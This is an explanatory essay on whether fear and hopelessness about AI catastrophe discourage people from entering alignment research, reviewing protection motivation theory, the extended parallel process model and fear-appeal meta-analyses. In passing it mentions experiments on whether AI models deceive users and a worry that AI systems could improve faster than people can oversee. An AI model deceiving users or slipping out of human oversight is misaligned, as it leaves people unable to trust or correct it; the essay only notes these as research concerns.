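# Fear, Perceived Efficacy and Disengagement among Prospective AI Alignment Researchers

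## Why might fear and hopelessness keep people out of AI alignment research?

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Many alignment researchers think that a powerful AI system with the wrong goals could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and tell potential recruits so. For about seventy years, psychologists have studied how people respond to frightening warnings, mostly in health campaigns. Some of their theories imply that a warning can drive people away from a subject if it leaves them with no effective way to respond. Hardly anyone has tested whether this happens to potential alignment researchers.

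"MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy," an April 2022 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the forum LessWrong, shows how hopelessness could discourage people from working on alignment. Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment since the 2000s. He published the post on April Fools' Day, but its pessimism was sincere. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem and that, since survival was unattainable, people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity. By this he meant improving the odds of survival, however hopeless they looked. He defended his bluntness by arguing that people do better to talk plainly about their situation. He also recognized that such pessimism might weaken motivation, because a chance of survival that low would still round to 0% after doubling.

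One commenter could not understand why so many readers had upvoted the post. They had not enjoyed it and did not expect it to make them happier or more productive at reducing the risk. Someone replied that the post and a technical report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment. The report's proposed strategy seemed unworkable to them, and the two texts together had made them realise that nobody knew what to do.

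Another reader wrote that the post had ended what willingness they had left to take the problem seriously, and that the whole community looked to them like a doomsday cult. A third shared much of Yudkowsky's pessimism, had no research ideas they thought worth trying, and said that they only cultivated their garden. The post apparently pushed one reader towards the work and another away from it, and did not change the third's position.

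### Whom the field recruits, and what it tells them

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, written for the UK's AI Security Institute, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues define the alignment problem as the challenge of ensuring that AI systems behave in ways that humans prefer. They call it urgent because people are handing consequential tasks to AI agents whose speed and opacity make them hard to supervise. Some alignment researchers run experiments on current systems, for instance to find out whether a model can deceive its users. Others use mathematics to study how future systems might behave.

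A prospective alignment researcher is someone with the skills or interest to do this work who has not yet committed to it. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, a guide from a career-advice nonprofit, describes suitable candidates as strong software engineers, people who could get into a leading doctoral programme in machine learning, or people with a very strong background in mathematics or theoretical computer science. (Recruiters tend to use the broader label "AI safety", which also covers work against misuse.) The organisation estimated that in 2022 only about 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce existential risks from AI. The field has grown since and is still recruiting. In September 2026 *Open Thread 451*, on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, advertised a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Its founder, the Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman, wanted to hire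 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and to grow to between 30 and 100 for September 2027. The blog pitched the institute to mathematicians who felt depressed by AI's recent successes in their field.

Recruiters talk about catastrophe because preventing it is why they want the work done. 80,000 Hours argues that misaligned systems could form and carry out plans that take away humanity's ability to influence the world, and calls this an existential threat to civilisation. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated the risk of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. His main worry was that companies would hand AI development over to AI systems, which could then improve faster than people could oversee. The same issue covered Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic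 over the possibility of extinction. His resignation post drew more than 170 million views. A newcomer in late 2026 has probably heard this warning before speaking to a recruiter.

Psychologists use the term "fear appeal" for a message that tries to persuade people by describing a danger that will follow if they ignore its advice. Anti-smoking leaflets are the standard example. Health campaigners who worry about frightening people can talk about fresh breath and saved money instead, but the danger is most of a recruiter's argument for doing alignment research. Better-paid work is often available elsewhere. In Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026), Matthew Khoriaty says he turned down a software job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 a year for an AI safety fellowship at a third of the salary because "the world is at risk".

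### Perceived threat and perceived efficacy

The psychological theories focus on a few of a person's beliefs. Suppose a mathematician has read the notice about Tsimerman's institute and is wondering whether to apply.

A prospective researcher's perceived threat depends on how severe she thinks the danger is and how likely she thinks it is to reach her. Psychologists call the likelihood part susceptibility. If she agrees that losing control of AI would be the worst event in history but puts the chance of it in her lifetime at one in ten thousand, she will probably not feel very threatened. If she accepts Hubinger's estimate, both severity and susceptibility are high.

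Response efficacy is a person's belief that a recommended action works against a danger. Here, it is the belief that alignment research, done well by anybody, makes a catastrophe less likely. 80,000 Hours says the problem seems "moderately tractable" but is highly uncertain about this, and it lists among the career's drawbacks that solutions might be very difficult to find. It also warns newcomers that somebody in the field will probably think their work is useless, whatever they work on. Yudkowsky was far more pessimistic in 2022.

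Self-efficacy is a prospective researcher's belief that she can carry out the action herself. Here, that means believing she can learn enough machine learning, have useful ideas and get hired. Recruiters publish some yardsticks for this. 80,000 Hours reports that Google DeepMind's safety team suggested one for engineers, which is whether they can reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. For theorists, 80,000 Hours suggests asking whether they could have got into a top-ten doctoral programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science.

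Perceived efficacy consists of response efficacy and self-efficacy, and either can be low without the other. The mathematician may be sure she can prove theorems but strongly doubt that theorems will restrain a powerful AI system. Her friend may think alignment research is the most valuable work in the world but feel nowhere near clever enough to do it. Neither is likely to apply, but an argument that would persuade one of them would not persuade the other.

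The conjecture is that high perceived threat combined with low perceived efficacy produces avoidance instead of action. People in the field had independently reached a similar idea. *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds*, a short gloss on Yudkowsky's post, says that people who care deeply about humanity's survival but believe that nothing they can do has a decent chance of securing it will often do nothing, and that they might give up alignment research and fall into paralysing depression or spend a technology salary on short-term pleasures. This is better read as a hypothesis, though the gloss treats it as a known fact of human psychology.

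Hopelessness alone can keep people out of alignment research, because people usually don't do things they think are useless. The conjecture is that fear also contributes, and that a frightened person who sees no remedy turns away from the subject because thinking about it is frightening, which psychologists call defensive avoidance. If so, the same person might have stayed more engaged had the danger seemed smaller. Someone who calmly judged the danger real but alignment research hopeless would look for another way to reduce the danger rather than avoid the subject.

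Pessimism about alignment research seems to have led MIRI to shift effort towards public communication and policy. In its April 2024 newsletter, MIRI (2024) reported that it had become increasingly pessimistic about solving the alignment problem in time and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments to halt frontier AI development. It made communication and policy its new top priority, while continuing to support some technical research. MIRI was still working on the dangers of AI, so the number of people who leave or decline technical work can't be taken as the number who are avoiding the subject.

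### Three claims about pessimism

Discussions of "doomerism" in the field tend to run three claims together.

The mildest explanation is that pessimism makes people feel worse. One reader of Yudkowsky's post wrote that it had brought them to tears. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a full-length reply, calls his framing demotivating and depressing, while granting that other people's minds may work differently. But people can be distressed without disengaging. The reader went on to suggest that the community write guidance on coping with such beliefs, and the full-length reply tried to offer a mindset that would serve the same goal better.

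The most important claim for recruitment is that pessimism makes fewer people enter the field. Establishing it would require comparing how many people took up the work after hearing a bleak account with how many similar people did after hearing a more hopeful one. The commenter whom the 2022 post "finally convinced" is one case against the claim, but it is unclear what "entering" meant for them. In a follow-up comment, apparently the same person planned to spend four days thinking about alignment and expected it to remain a hobby after that, because they lived in Europe and knew of no organisations there that did such work. Intending to work on a problem, applying for a position and holding one are different outcomes, and a message could make more people intend to do the work without changing how many hold positions.

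Urgency can also change how people enter the field. Skye Gunasekaran, who researches collaboration between AI agents and was at the same San Francisco gathering as Khoriaty, told Marketplace that she was questioning her plans for a PhD. According to 80,000 Hours, the vast majority of people who lead alignment research projects have one. If fear of an early catastrophe makes slow training look pointless, the field could lose some future research leaders, even if they never avoided the subject or felt hopeless.

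The remaining claim is that pessimism makes entrants give up sooner. Yudkowsky wrote that he had fought hardest when he thought humanity's chance of survival was around 50%, that he had partly burned himself out doing so, and that by 2022 he was trying a little less hard. Lower perceived efficacy could explain this, but exhaustion could explain it just as well. His career had also lasted some two decades by then, so his experience is a poor guide to what happens to people in their first year.

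Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others. A bleak message might repel many people at the start and leave a small group who persist for years, or it might attract people by alarming them and then wear them out. Most of the available evidence is about attitudes and intentions, which bear more on whether people enter the field than on whether they stay.

### The evidence and the people in it

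The largest body of research by far consists of experiments on health messages. Researchers randomly assign people to read a stronger or weaker warning, with or without advice that looks effective, and measure their attitudes, intentions and sometimes behaviour. Random assignment lets them identify the effects of the message. The participants are students, patients and members of the public, and the advice usually concerns something people can do alone for their own benefit, such as getting vaccinated.

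Laboratory studies of control began with experiments that exposed animals, and later people, to unpleasant events they could not stop, then tested whether they would still try to escape once they could. These studies are more relevant to the third claim than to the second, though the events were short and the subjects had not chosen to take part.

More recently, researchers have begun to test messages about AI risk directly. Most participants have been members of the general public, though, and the researchers have mostly measured worry, beliefs and support for policies. Support for regulating AI does not show that a person has considered changing career.

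Only field data and testimony involve prospective alignment researchers themselves, but these have the opposite weakness, because the people in them selected themselves. The commenters of 2022 chose to read Yudkowsky. A couple of dozen people came to the San Francisco gathering, and everyone the Marketplace reporter spoke with there described rearranging or speeding up their life plans because of the danger, but an event about slowing down AI mostly draws people who already want to do something about it. Anyone whom fear had driven from the subject would not have been there or commenting on LessWrong.

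Field data also mix people who avoid AI safety with people who were rejected from it. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, describes months of applying for positions in AI safety, "mostly unsuccessfully, so far". Garg responded by collecting and classifying the projects on offer at four training programmes to see where the field was placing its bets, so Garg was hardly avoiding the topic. 80,000 Hours attributes part of the difficulty of getting a job to a shortage of managers. Repeated rejection may well lower a person's self-efficacy over time, but changing the tone of recruitment would not bring in capable applicants whom nobody hires.

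Because experimenters use different scales, they often report results as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. If people who read a warning average 5.5 on a scale of intention, people who did not read it average 5.0, and the standard deviation is 1, then d is 0.5. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If d is 0.2 and scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the higher group scores above about 58% of the lower group.

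A small effect (d) can still matter when the outcome is rare. If interest in alignment research follows a bell curve and only people more than two standard deviations above the average ever enter the field, about 2.3% of people enter. A message that lowered everyone's interest by 0.2 standard deviations would cut that share to about 1.4%, a loss of nearly two in five entrants. This calculation assumes that the message moves everyone by the same amount in the same direction, which the replies to Yudkowsky's post give reason to doubt.

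## How do protection motivation theory and the extended parallel process model work?

In a famous 1953 experiment on fear appeals, the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high-school students lectures on dental hygiene that differed in how frightening they were. The most frightening lecture worked worst, and the students who heard the mildest one reported the biggest improvement in their habits. Many later experiments found that more frightening messages worked better, and psychologists have been trying to explain both results since.

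Janis came to think of fear as a drive, an unpleasant state that people try to reduce. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* (Demirtaş-Madran, 2021) explains that, in this theory, following the advice brings relief if it looks likely to remove the danger. If it doesn't, people can get relief by ignoring the danger or rejecting the message. The theory therefore predicts that persuasion rises with fear up to an optimum and then falls, in an inverted U. But nobody could say beforehand where the optimum lay, so almost any result would fit the curve.

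In 1970 Howard Leventhal separated people's emotional reaction to a danger from their beliefs about it. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Perceived Severity* (2020), he did so because behaviour seemed to be associated with beliefs but not with emotional arousal. In his parallel process model, people deal with the danger and with their fear at the same time. Someone who finds a lump might book a scan and also have a drink to calm her nerves.

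Ronald Rogers developed protection motivation theory (PMT), published in 1975 and revised in 1983, to explain which beliefs make a frightening message persuasive. It gave fear itself only an indirect role. Kim Witte, a communication researcher, made fear central again in 1992 with the extended parallel process model (EPPM). She argued in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* that existing theories explained why stronger warnings often worked but not why they sometimes backfired.

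### Protection motivation theory

Protection motivation is a person's motivation to protect herself from a danger. Researchers often measure it as an intention to follow the advice. In the 1983 version of PMT it depends on how she judges the threat and how she judges her means of coping with it:

threat appraisal = severity + vulnerability − rewards of carrying on as before

coping appraisal = response efficacy + self-efficacy − costs of responding

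Vulnerability is Rogers's word for susceptibility. The rewards are whatever makes the risky behavior attractive, such as the pleasure of smoking or the approval of friends who smoke. The costs are the money, effort and discomfort of following the advice. According to *Effectiveness of Protection Motivation Theory on clinical factors*, a review of PMT's use with heart patients, a person protects herself only if her beliefs about the threat outweigh the rewards and her beliefs about efficacy outweigh the costs.

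These terms suit a career choice quite well. For the mathematician wondering whether to apply to Tsimerman's institute, the rewards of carrying on include her colleagues and the pleasure of work she trained for. The costs of responding include learning machine learning and perhaps moving to another city. A pay cut could count as either a lost reward or a cost of responding, so anyone applying the formulas to careers would have to avoid counting it twice.

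Rogers's 1975 version had only three beliefs, and it multiplied them:

protection motivation = severity × vulnerability × response efficacy

Multiplying makes intuitive sense, because a person has no reason to act if the danger can't reach her or if nothing can be done about it. Suppose the mathematician rates each belief from 0 to 1, and gives severity 1, vulnerability 0.5 and response efficacy 0.1. The product is 0.05. An argument that raises her response efficacy to 0.2 doubles the product to 0.1, but it raises the sum of the three ratings only from 1.6 to 1.7, or about 6%. If she becomes certain that alignment research can't work, the product is zero however frightened she is, while the sum is still 1.5.

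Rogers switched to adding the factors within each appraisal because experiments had not supported the multiplicative pattern. He still expected the two appraisals to interact, so the effect of a threat would depend on how well people thought they could cope with it.

Small samples may be part of the reason that experimenters didn't find the multiplicative pattern. According to the National Cancer Institute, Neil Weinstein pointed out in 2000 that researchers comparing groups of people would struggle to detect it with fewer than 400 participants. Weinstein did find that severity and vulnerability multiplied, but only when people thought the event less likely than not. Nobody seems to have checked whether this holds for AI, but if it does, a prospective alignment researcher who doubles her estimate of the risk from 10% to 20% might feel about twice as threatened.

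### The extended parallel process model

Witte kept the four beliefs Rogers had ended up with and dropped the rewards and costs. In the EPPM, a person judges the threat first. If she thinks the danger is trivial or won't reach her, she ignores the message, whatever she thinks of the advice.

Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, gives the example of radon, a radioactive gas that builds up in houses and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 US officials said that 80 million households should test for it. Testing was cheap and the problem was fairly easy to fix, but the public underestimated the danger and did little. Many capable programmers probably respond similarly to warnings about AI. They have no fear to control, so more hopeful talk about alignment research would not bring them in.

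If the threat seems high, the person becomes frightened and considers whether she can do anything about it. If her perceived efficacy is high, she goes into danger control, thinking about the danger and acting to reduce it. Otherwise she goes into fear control and tries to reduce the fear rather than the danger. In Witte's summary, perceived threat determines how strongly people respond, and perceived efficacy determines which kind of response they make.

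Witte's critical point is where perceived threat begins to outweigh perceived efficacy. People with high efficacy never reach it, so stronger warnings make them more likely to act. People with low efficacy reach it almost at once and reject any serious warning. People with moderate efficacy respond to stronger warnings until they reach it, then give up. This last pattern reproduces Janis's inverted U and explains its peak as the point where threat overtakes efficacy.

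Recruiters should perhaps worry most about students who are moderately hopeful about alignment research. A speaker who put the risk of catastrophe at 10% might draw such a student in, while one who put it at 90% might drive her off, even if her opinion of the research stayed the same. In practice, the bleaker talk would probably lower her response efficacy too, since people who put the risk at 90% usually do so partly because they expect alignment research to fail.

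Fear control takes several forms. *Managing Fear to Promote Healthy Change* (Ferrara, Roberto and Witte, 2012) describes a woman who hears a message about breast cancer screening but thinks that screening doesn't work, or that she has no time or money for it. She might ignore the information (defensive avoidance), refuse to believe that the danger is real (denial), or decide that the message is manipulative and reject it (reactance). A machine-learning student might likewise mute every account that mentions AI risk, decide that the whole subject is science fiction, or get angry at recruiters for scaring people into badly paid jobs.

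Fear control is harder to diagnose with AI than with cancer. Doctors agree that breast cancer is dangerous, so a woman who denies it is mistaken, and fear may explain why. But informed people disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, and a student may dismiss the idea because she has looked at the arguments and found them weak. The reader who compared the alignment community to a doomsday cult in 2022 may have been managing fear or may have thought the community was wrong, and we can't tell which from the comment.

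Avoidance is also hard to measure. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* measured denial, thought suppression and reappraisal in an online survey but left out avoidance because it was too difficult to capture that way. Witte had run into a similar problem and pointed out that people who are defensively avoiding a threat won't know that they are.

### Where the two models disagree

Both models predict that a frightened person with high perceived efficacy will act. They disagree about a frightened person who sees no effective response.

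Suppose such a person hears an even more frightening talk. In the 1975 version of PMT, her motivation stays at zero if her response efficacy is zero, and rises slightly if her response efficacy is just above zero. In the 1983 version, the extra threat increases her motivation unless its interaction with her coping appraisal cancels the gain. In the EPPM, the talk pushes her further into fear control, so she should avoid the subject more. A strong enough interaction could also make motivation fall in PMT, so an experiment that found a fall would rule out threat and coping appraisal simply adding together, but wouldn't refute PMT as a whole.

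It is also unclear whether the EPPM predicts that a frightening message with no remedy does harm or only that it fails to help. Ferrara and colleagues consider the usual four-group experiment, which varies threat and efficacy separately. They take the EPPM to predict that people who get both a strong threat and strong efficacy will be most persuaded, and that the other three groups will be about equal. On this reading, a frightening message with no remedy works no worse than a mild one with no remedy. An additive model predicts that the two groups with only one strong component will fall between the other two, and a meta-analysis from 2000 favoured that pattern. For a recruiter, a frightening talk with no remedy would be merely ineffective on Ferrara and colleagues' reading, but could drive potential recruits away if the EPPM predicts harm.

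The models also differ in how they explain people who ignore the advice. According to Ferrara and colleagues, earlier theories of fear appeals concentrated on people who followed the advice and put everyone else in one no-response category. The EPPM divides that category into people whom the message left unmoved and people who are controlling their fear. A researcher couldn't distinguish these groups from application numbers, and would have to ask people how frightened they were and whether they were avoiding the subject.

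Fear plays a larger role in the EPPM, where it directly causes avoidance and denial, than in PMT, where it acts only by changing how severe and likely the danger seems. *The Effects of Perceived Threat and Efficacy* (2021) tested the EPPM by surveying 164 people twice during the COVID-19 pandemic. The results supported the model's predictions about danger control. People who felt more threatened were more afraid, fear and self-efficacy predicted intentions to take precautions, and intentions predicted later behaviour.

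The study gave less support to the predictions about fear control. People with lower efficacy showed more defensive avoidance and rejection of the message, as Witte would expect, but frightened people showed no more of either than others, and sometimes less. Hopelessness, more than fear, seems to have turned people away. The study was small and observational, and it concerned precautions against a virus, but it counts against the idea that fear helps drive alignment researchers to disengage, which is what distinguishes the conjecture from ordinary discouragement.

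PMT accounts for pay better than the EPPM because it includes rewards and costs, which the EPPM leaves out. If two students give identical ratings for severity, susceptibility, response efficacy and self-efficacy, but one has a $200,000 offer from Amazon, PMT predicts that the student with the offer will be less motivated to do alignment research. The EPPM predicts no difference. Researchers who measured only the EPPM's four beliefs could therefore mistake the attraction of a well-paid job for defensive avoidance.

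### Scoring a machine-learning student

In 1996 Witte and three colleagues published the Risk Behavior Diagnosis Scale, which health workers can use to find out whether an audience is in danger control or fear control. It has three statements for each of the four beliefs. The severity statements, for example, are that the threat is severe, serious and significant. People rate their agreement from 1 to 7, according to *Knowledge, risk perception and uptake of COVID-19 vaccination among internally displaced persons*, a Nigerian study that adapted the scale, though the National Cancer Institute gives five response options. The scorer then subtracts perceived threat from perceived efficacy. A positive result indicates danger control and a negative one fear control.

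A hypothetical machine-learning student who has read a lot about AI risk might rate severity 7, susceptibility 6, response efficacy 2 and self-efficacy 5. She thinks she could do alignment research but doubts that it will work. Her ratings average 6.5 for threat and 3.5 for efficacy. Subtracting threat from efficacy gives −3, so the rule predicts fear control, meaning that she would avoid the subject, deny the danger or resent the people who warned her. Witte advised talking to such an audience about effective responses without mentioning the threat.

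This diagnosis is reasonable. But if the student becomes much more hopeful and rates both response efficacy and self-efficacy at 6, her score is 6 − 6.5 = −0.5, and the rule still predicts fear control.

Anyone who rates threat at 6.5 would need an efficacy average above 6.5 to avoid that prediction. If both efficacy beliefs are rated in whole numbers, only one of the 49 possible combinations, 7 and 7, gives a positive score. Two give exactly zero, and the other 46 give negative scores, which indicate fear control.

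This isn't plausible. An alignment researcher might rate severity 7, susceptibility 5, response efficacy 4 and self-efficacy 7, because she is good at her job and thinks the field has a fair chance. Her mean efficacy minus her mean threat is 5.5 − 6 = −0.5, so the rule would put her in fear control even though she spends every working day on the danger. Many working researchers would probably give similar ratings, in which case the rule would misclassify much of the field.

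Subtracting one score from the other works only if a point of threat equals a point of efficacy, and nothing in the questionnaire ensures that. Someone asked whether condoms prevent HIV infection can reasonably answer 7. Few people would give 7 to the claim that alignment research will prevent a catastrophe, but almost everyone would give 7 to the severity of human extinction. Severity ratings also clustered at the top of the scale in Witte's pilot work on AIDS, where most students called the disease extremely serious whichever message they had read. She had to ask them instead to rank dying of AIDS against other deaths, such as drowning, burning and being buried alive.

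In her 1995 studies, Witte converted threat and efficacy into standard scores before subtracting. These scores measure how many standard deviations each person is from the sample average. This solves the problem of units, but each diagnosis then depends on who else filled in the questionnaire. Suppose our original student's threat rating is average for her class and efficacy ratings have a standard deviation of 1. If the class averages 2.5 for efficacy, her rating of 3.5 is one standard deviation above average, which puts her in danger control. If the class averages 4.5, the same answers put her in fear control.

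The standardised rule also tends to split any audience roughly in half, however frightened the audience is. It placed 20 students in danger control and 19 in fear control in Witte's first study, and 78 and 67 in the second.

Results from those studies were weak, and Witte presented them as preliminary. In the larger one, students in the danger-control group had more favourable attitudes to condoms, but their average intention to use them was 5.68, against 5.64 in the supposed fear-control group. The danger-control group was also slightly more inclined to call the message exaggerated or boring, the reverse of Witte's prediction. She suggested that people who were already protecting themselves might have needed the message less.

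In the smaller study, the fear-control group scored significantly higher on defensive avoidance. But the two questions measuring it asked whether readers' first instinct was to want to protect themselves from AIDS. Someone who answers no may simply be unmotivated, and PMT predicts low motivation from low efficacy without any defensive process. The larger study added a question about wanting to think about AIDS and found a smaller difference that was not statistically significant.

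Other researchers have used cut-offs instead of subtraction. *Risk perception and behavior in Egyptian adolescent pesticide applicators* counted threat or efficacy as high if a person's average answer was at least "agree", or 4 on a five-point scale. The equivalent on a seven-point scale is 5.5. The hopeful student with an efficacy of 6 would then count as high on both threat and efficacy and likely to act, while the original student would still count as frightened and low on efficacy. This seems a better way to apply the EPPM to prospective alignment researchers, though the cut-off is arbitrary and people just above and below it will differ little.

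### Popova's critique

Lucy Popova reviewed research on the EPPM in 2012. She thought that Witte had developed its concepts thoroughly but that researchers measured some of them inconsistently. She found that none of the model's 12 formal propositions had unequivocal support and that researchers had never explicitly tested a few of them. She also questioned several of the model's assumptions.

One of these is that the beliefs add together. A sceptic who rates human extinction 7 for severity and 1 for susceptibility would then have a threat score of 4, the middle of the scale. If her efficacy averages 3.5, the subtraction rule puts her in fear control over something she doesn't expect to happen. This contradicts the EPPM, under which she shouldn't respond at all, because Ferrara and colleagues count a threat as high only if both severity and susceptibility are high.

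Popova also discussed the model's thresholds. Witte held that threat must reach a certain level before people consider acting, but as the National Cancer Institute notes, she never gave a number for that level. She also expected the critical point to vary with the topic and the audience. As with Janis's curve, if a frightening message fails, a researcher can always say that the threat was too low to register or so high that it passed the critical point. Testing the model on prospective alignment researchers would require setting both levels before collecting the data.

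Popova was also concerned about time. The EPPM describes one person responding to one message, but people may spend years deciding whether to work on alignment. A student might avoid the subject for months after a frightening talk, then return to it when a friend gets a job in the field. Researchers who surveyed this student a week after the talk would find fear control, but two years later they would find danger control.

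Defenders of the EPPM can partly answer Popova's remaining objection, that the model doesn't account for the state an audience is already in. Witte wrote in 1995 that people are often in danger control or fear control before they see a message, and she designed the subtraction rule to find out which. The objection therefore applies better to experimenters who assume their participants start in neither state. *The Fear Management Model* proposes to repair the EPPM by adding hope and revising the relationship between danger control and fear control. Its 14 propositions would also need testing.

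The audience's existing fear mattered a great deal in one experiment that Ferrara and colleagues describe. Researchers randomly assigned 434 students at the University of Namibia to read different messages about HIV or none. Most students, including those who read nothing, said they were terrified of the disease. The more frightening messages neither increased their fear nor backfired. Messages about the effectiveness of condoms also had little effect on attitudes or intentions, although students who already had higher perceived efficacy tended to use condoms more.

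Some prospective alignment researchers may resemble those students. If so, another alarming talk might harm them less than the EPPM implies, and another reassuring talk might help them less.

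## Do frightening messages backfire when they offer no effective response?

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two hypotheses about frightening messages that offer no effective response. Under the strong hypothesis, such a message backfires, leaving people less inclined to follow its advice than if they had seen a milder message or none. Under the weak hypothesis, it does not backfire, but it persuades people less than a frightening message that offers an effective response, and may not persuade them at all.

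Experiments on health messages mostly support the weak hypothesis. But few experimenters have told participants that no response works. Most have measured only whether people accept the advice, so their results can't show whether those who reject it are avoiding the subject.

### The largest meta-analysis

Tannenbaum and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis of 127 articles, which covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In each experiment, one group got a frightening message and another got a milder message, a neutral one or none. For each experiment, the researchers averaged whatever it had measured of people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

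Overall, the frightening messages moved people in the recommended direction by d = 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35), so the average person who got the frightening message scored above about 61% of the comparison group.

Some messages included an efficacy statement, which told people that the advice works, that they can follow it, or both. These messages had an average effect of 0.43. Messages without an efficacy statement had an average effect of 0.21, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.29, so they also worked better than the comparison. Tannenbaum and colleagues therefore rejected the strong hypothesis and accepted the weak one, concluding that they had identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire.

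They also tested Janis's inverted U, which predicts that very frightening messages work worse than moderately frightening ones. Only 21 samples had at least three levels of fear, which a fair test requires. The most frightening messages did 0.05 worse than the moderate ones, which is practically no difference, but the interval ran from −0.34 to 0.24, so the test could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

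Messages had an effect of 0.43 when they recommended something people do once, such as getting vaccinated, and 0.21 when they recommended something people must keep doing, such as exercising. Applying for a fellowship is a one-time action, while alignment research takes years. If the pattern carries over, a frightening talk would increase applications more than it would increase the number of people who stay in the field.

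That inference is weak even for health messages. Because experiments were not randomly assigned to recommend one-time actions, those that did may differ from the others in ways that explain the result, as Tannenbaum and colleagues acknowledge. The same problem affects most of the evidence on efficacy statements, because experimenters who included them may also have written better messages.

The only messages with a negative average effect mentioned death and asked people to give up something that boosted their self-esteem, such as tanning. The average across 18 samples was −0.11, with an interval from −0.41 to 0.18, so these messages may not have done any harm. A mathematician who is proud of her field might see leaving it for alignment research as a similar sacrifice, though tanning is a remote comparison.

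### What it means to leave out the remedy

When a message doesn't mention efficacy, readers fall back on what they already believe, so they may still have hope. Most people who read about tetanus already know that there is a vaccine and trust it, and smokers don't need a leaflet to tell them that quitting reduces the danger.

The average of 0.21 could therefore hide backfire among the people the EPPM is about. Suppose half the readers of a message already believe the advice works and the other half don't. If the message moves the believers by 0.5 in the recommended direction and the others by 0.08 in the opposite direction, the average is 0.21. Researchers would then report that the message works without an efficacy statement, even though it backfired among the readers who didn't believe the advice works.

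This probably matters more for AI than for tetanus. Someone who hears for the first time that AI could end humanity has never seen alignment research succeed, so a talk that leaves out the remedy may leave her without one. Some experimenters have run a better test of the strong hypothesis by telling people that the recommended action doesn't work.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated those experiments from the ones that said nothing about efficacy. They included 158 comparisons with 19,736 people and counted only intentions and behaviour, leaving out attitudes. The average effect was 0.31, close to Tannenbaum and colleagues' figure, as expected given that the two analyses shared many experiments. They then sorted the frightening messages by the information each gave about response efficacy and self-efficacy.

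| What the frightening message told people | Comparisons | Effect (d) against a milder message or none |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended action works | 81 | 0.35 |
| Nothing about whether it works | 60 | 0.18 |
| It doesn't work, or works badly | 17 | 0.23 |
| They are able to do it | 44 | 0.29 |
| Nothing about whether they are able to do it | 104 | 0.31 |
| It is hard to do | 10 | 0.09 |

Frightening messages had a larger effect when they also told people that the recommended action works. Telling people that they could take the action made no difference, even when the message also told them that it works. This is hard to reconcile with PMT and the EPPM, which predict that people need both beliefs.

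Even when a message said that the recommended action fails, people moved slightly towards taking it. Bigsby and Albarracín give an interval of 0.19 to 0.28 for this effect, which looks too narrow for 1,311 people. Ordinary sampling error would give roughly 0.12 to 0.34, which is still above zero.

Bigsby and Albarracín warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few comparisons. They suggest that experimenters may have made the frightened group's messages more persuasive in other ways, or that any mention of efficacy, even a negative one, makes people think about what they could do.

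The discouraging messages were also mild. One told readers that they could become infected with HIV even while using a condom, and another described breast self-examination as less effective at detecting cancer. A reader could believe either message and still sensibly use condoms or examine her breasts. Yudkowsky, by contrast, told his readers in 2022 that survival was unattainable. Few experimenters have used messages nearly that discouraging, and Bigsby and Albarracín suspect that this is because researchers consider it unethical to lower people's sense of efficacy.

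Telling people that the action is hard came closest to cancelling the effect of the warning. The average effect was 0.09, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.23, but this is based on only 575 people. In one of these experiments, a message urging people with bulimia to seek help said that admitting the problem to a stranger would probably be difficult. Recruiters who stress how few applicants succeed make a similar statement, and the experiments suggest that it could weaken an alarming message without reversing it.

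### How much a remedy adds

Bigsby and Albarracín also looked at the experiments that randomly varied both how frightening the message was and what it told people about efficacy. Only 15 of their 84 articles reported such experiments, giving 19 comparisons and 2,166 people. When the message was frightening, adding encouraging information about efficacy raised intentions and behaviour by d = 0.79, a large effect. The effect was 0.73 when the information covered only response efficacy and 0.81 when it also covered self-efficacy, but the difference was not statistically significant.

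This gives better evidence that a remedy helps, because the experimenters controlled which messages had one. But the 0.79 compares frightened people who heard about a remedy with frightened people who didn't or who heard that it fails. It can't show whether the second group would have been better off hearing nothing, as the strong hypothesis claims.

It is also weaker evidence against the importance of self-efficacy than it looks. Only one of the experiments, Wurtele and Maddux's 1987 study of exercise, varied response efficacy and self-efficacy separately, so nobody can estimate the effect of self-efficacy alone from the others.

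An earlier meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues suggests the opposite. It covered attempts to make people feel more at risk, including some that weren't fear appeals. Bigsby and Albarracín report that the attempts that also raised people's response efficacy had an effect of 0.38 compared with those that didn't, based on only eight samples. The attempts that raised both response efficacy and self-efficacy had an effect of 0.98, based on only seven.

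Reading that something will be easy may not make anyone feel more capable, but people who do come to feel more capable may be much more likely to act. This would explain both results, because Sheeran and colleagues selected interventions that had changed what people believed about themselves, while Bigsby and Albarracín's coders recorded only the content of the messages. A recruiter probably can't convince a self-doubting programmer that she is clever enough for alignment research by telling her so, but she might believe it after reproducing a machine-learning paper.

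The two large meta-analyses disagree about how much the effects of fear appeals vary. Tannenbaum and colleagues estimated that 85% of the variation between results reflected real differences between experiments and the rest was chance. Based on that estimate and the sample sizes, the standard deviation of the true effects would be about 0.45. If the true effects follow a bell curve around the average of 0.29, about a quarter of the frightening messages did worse than the comparison.

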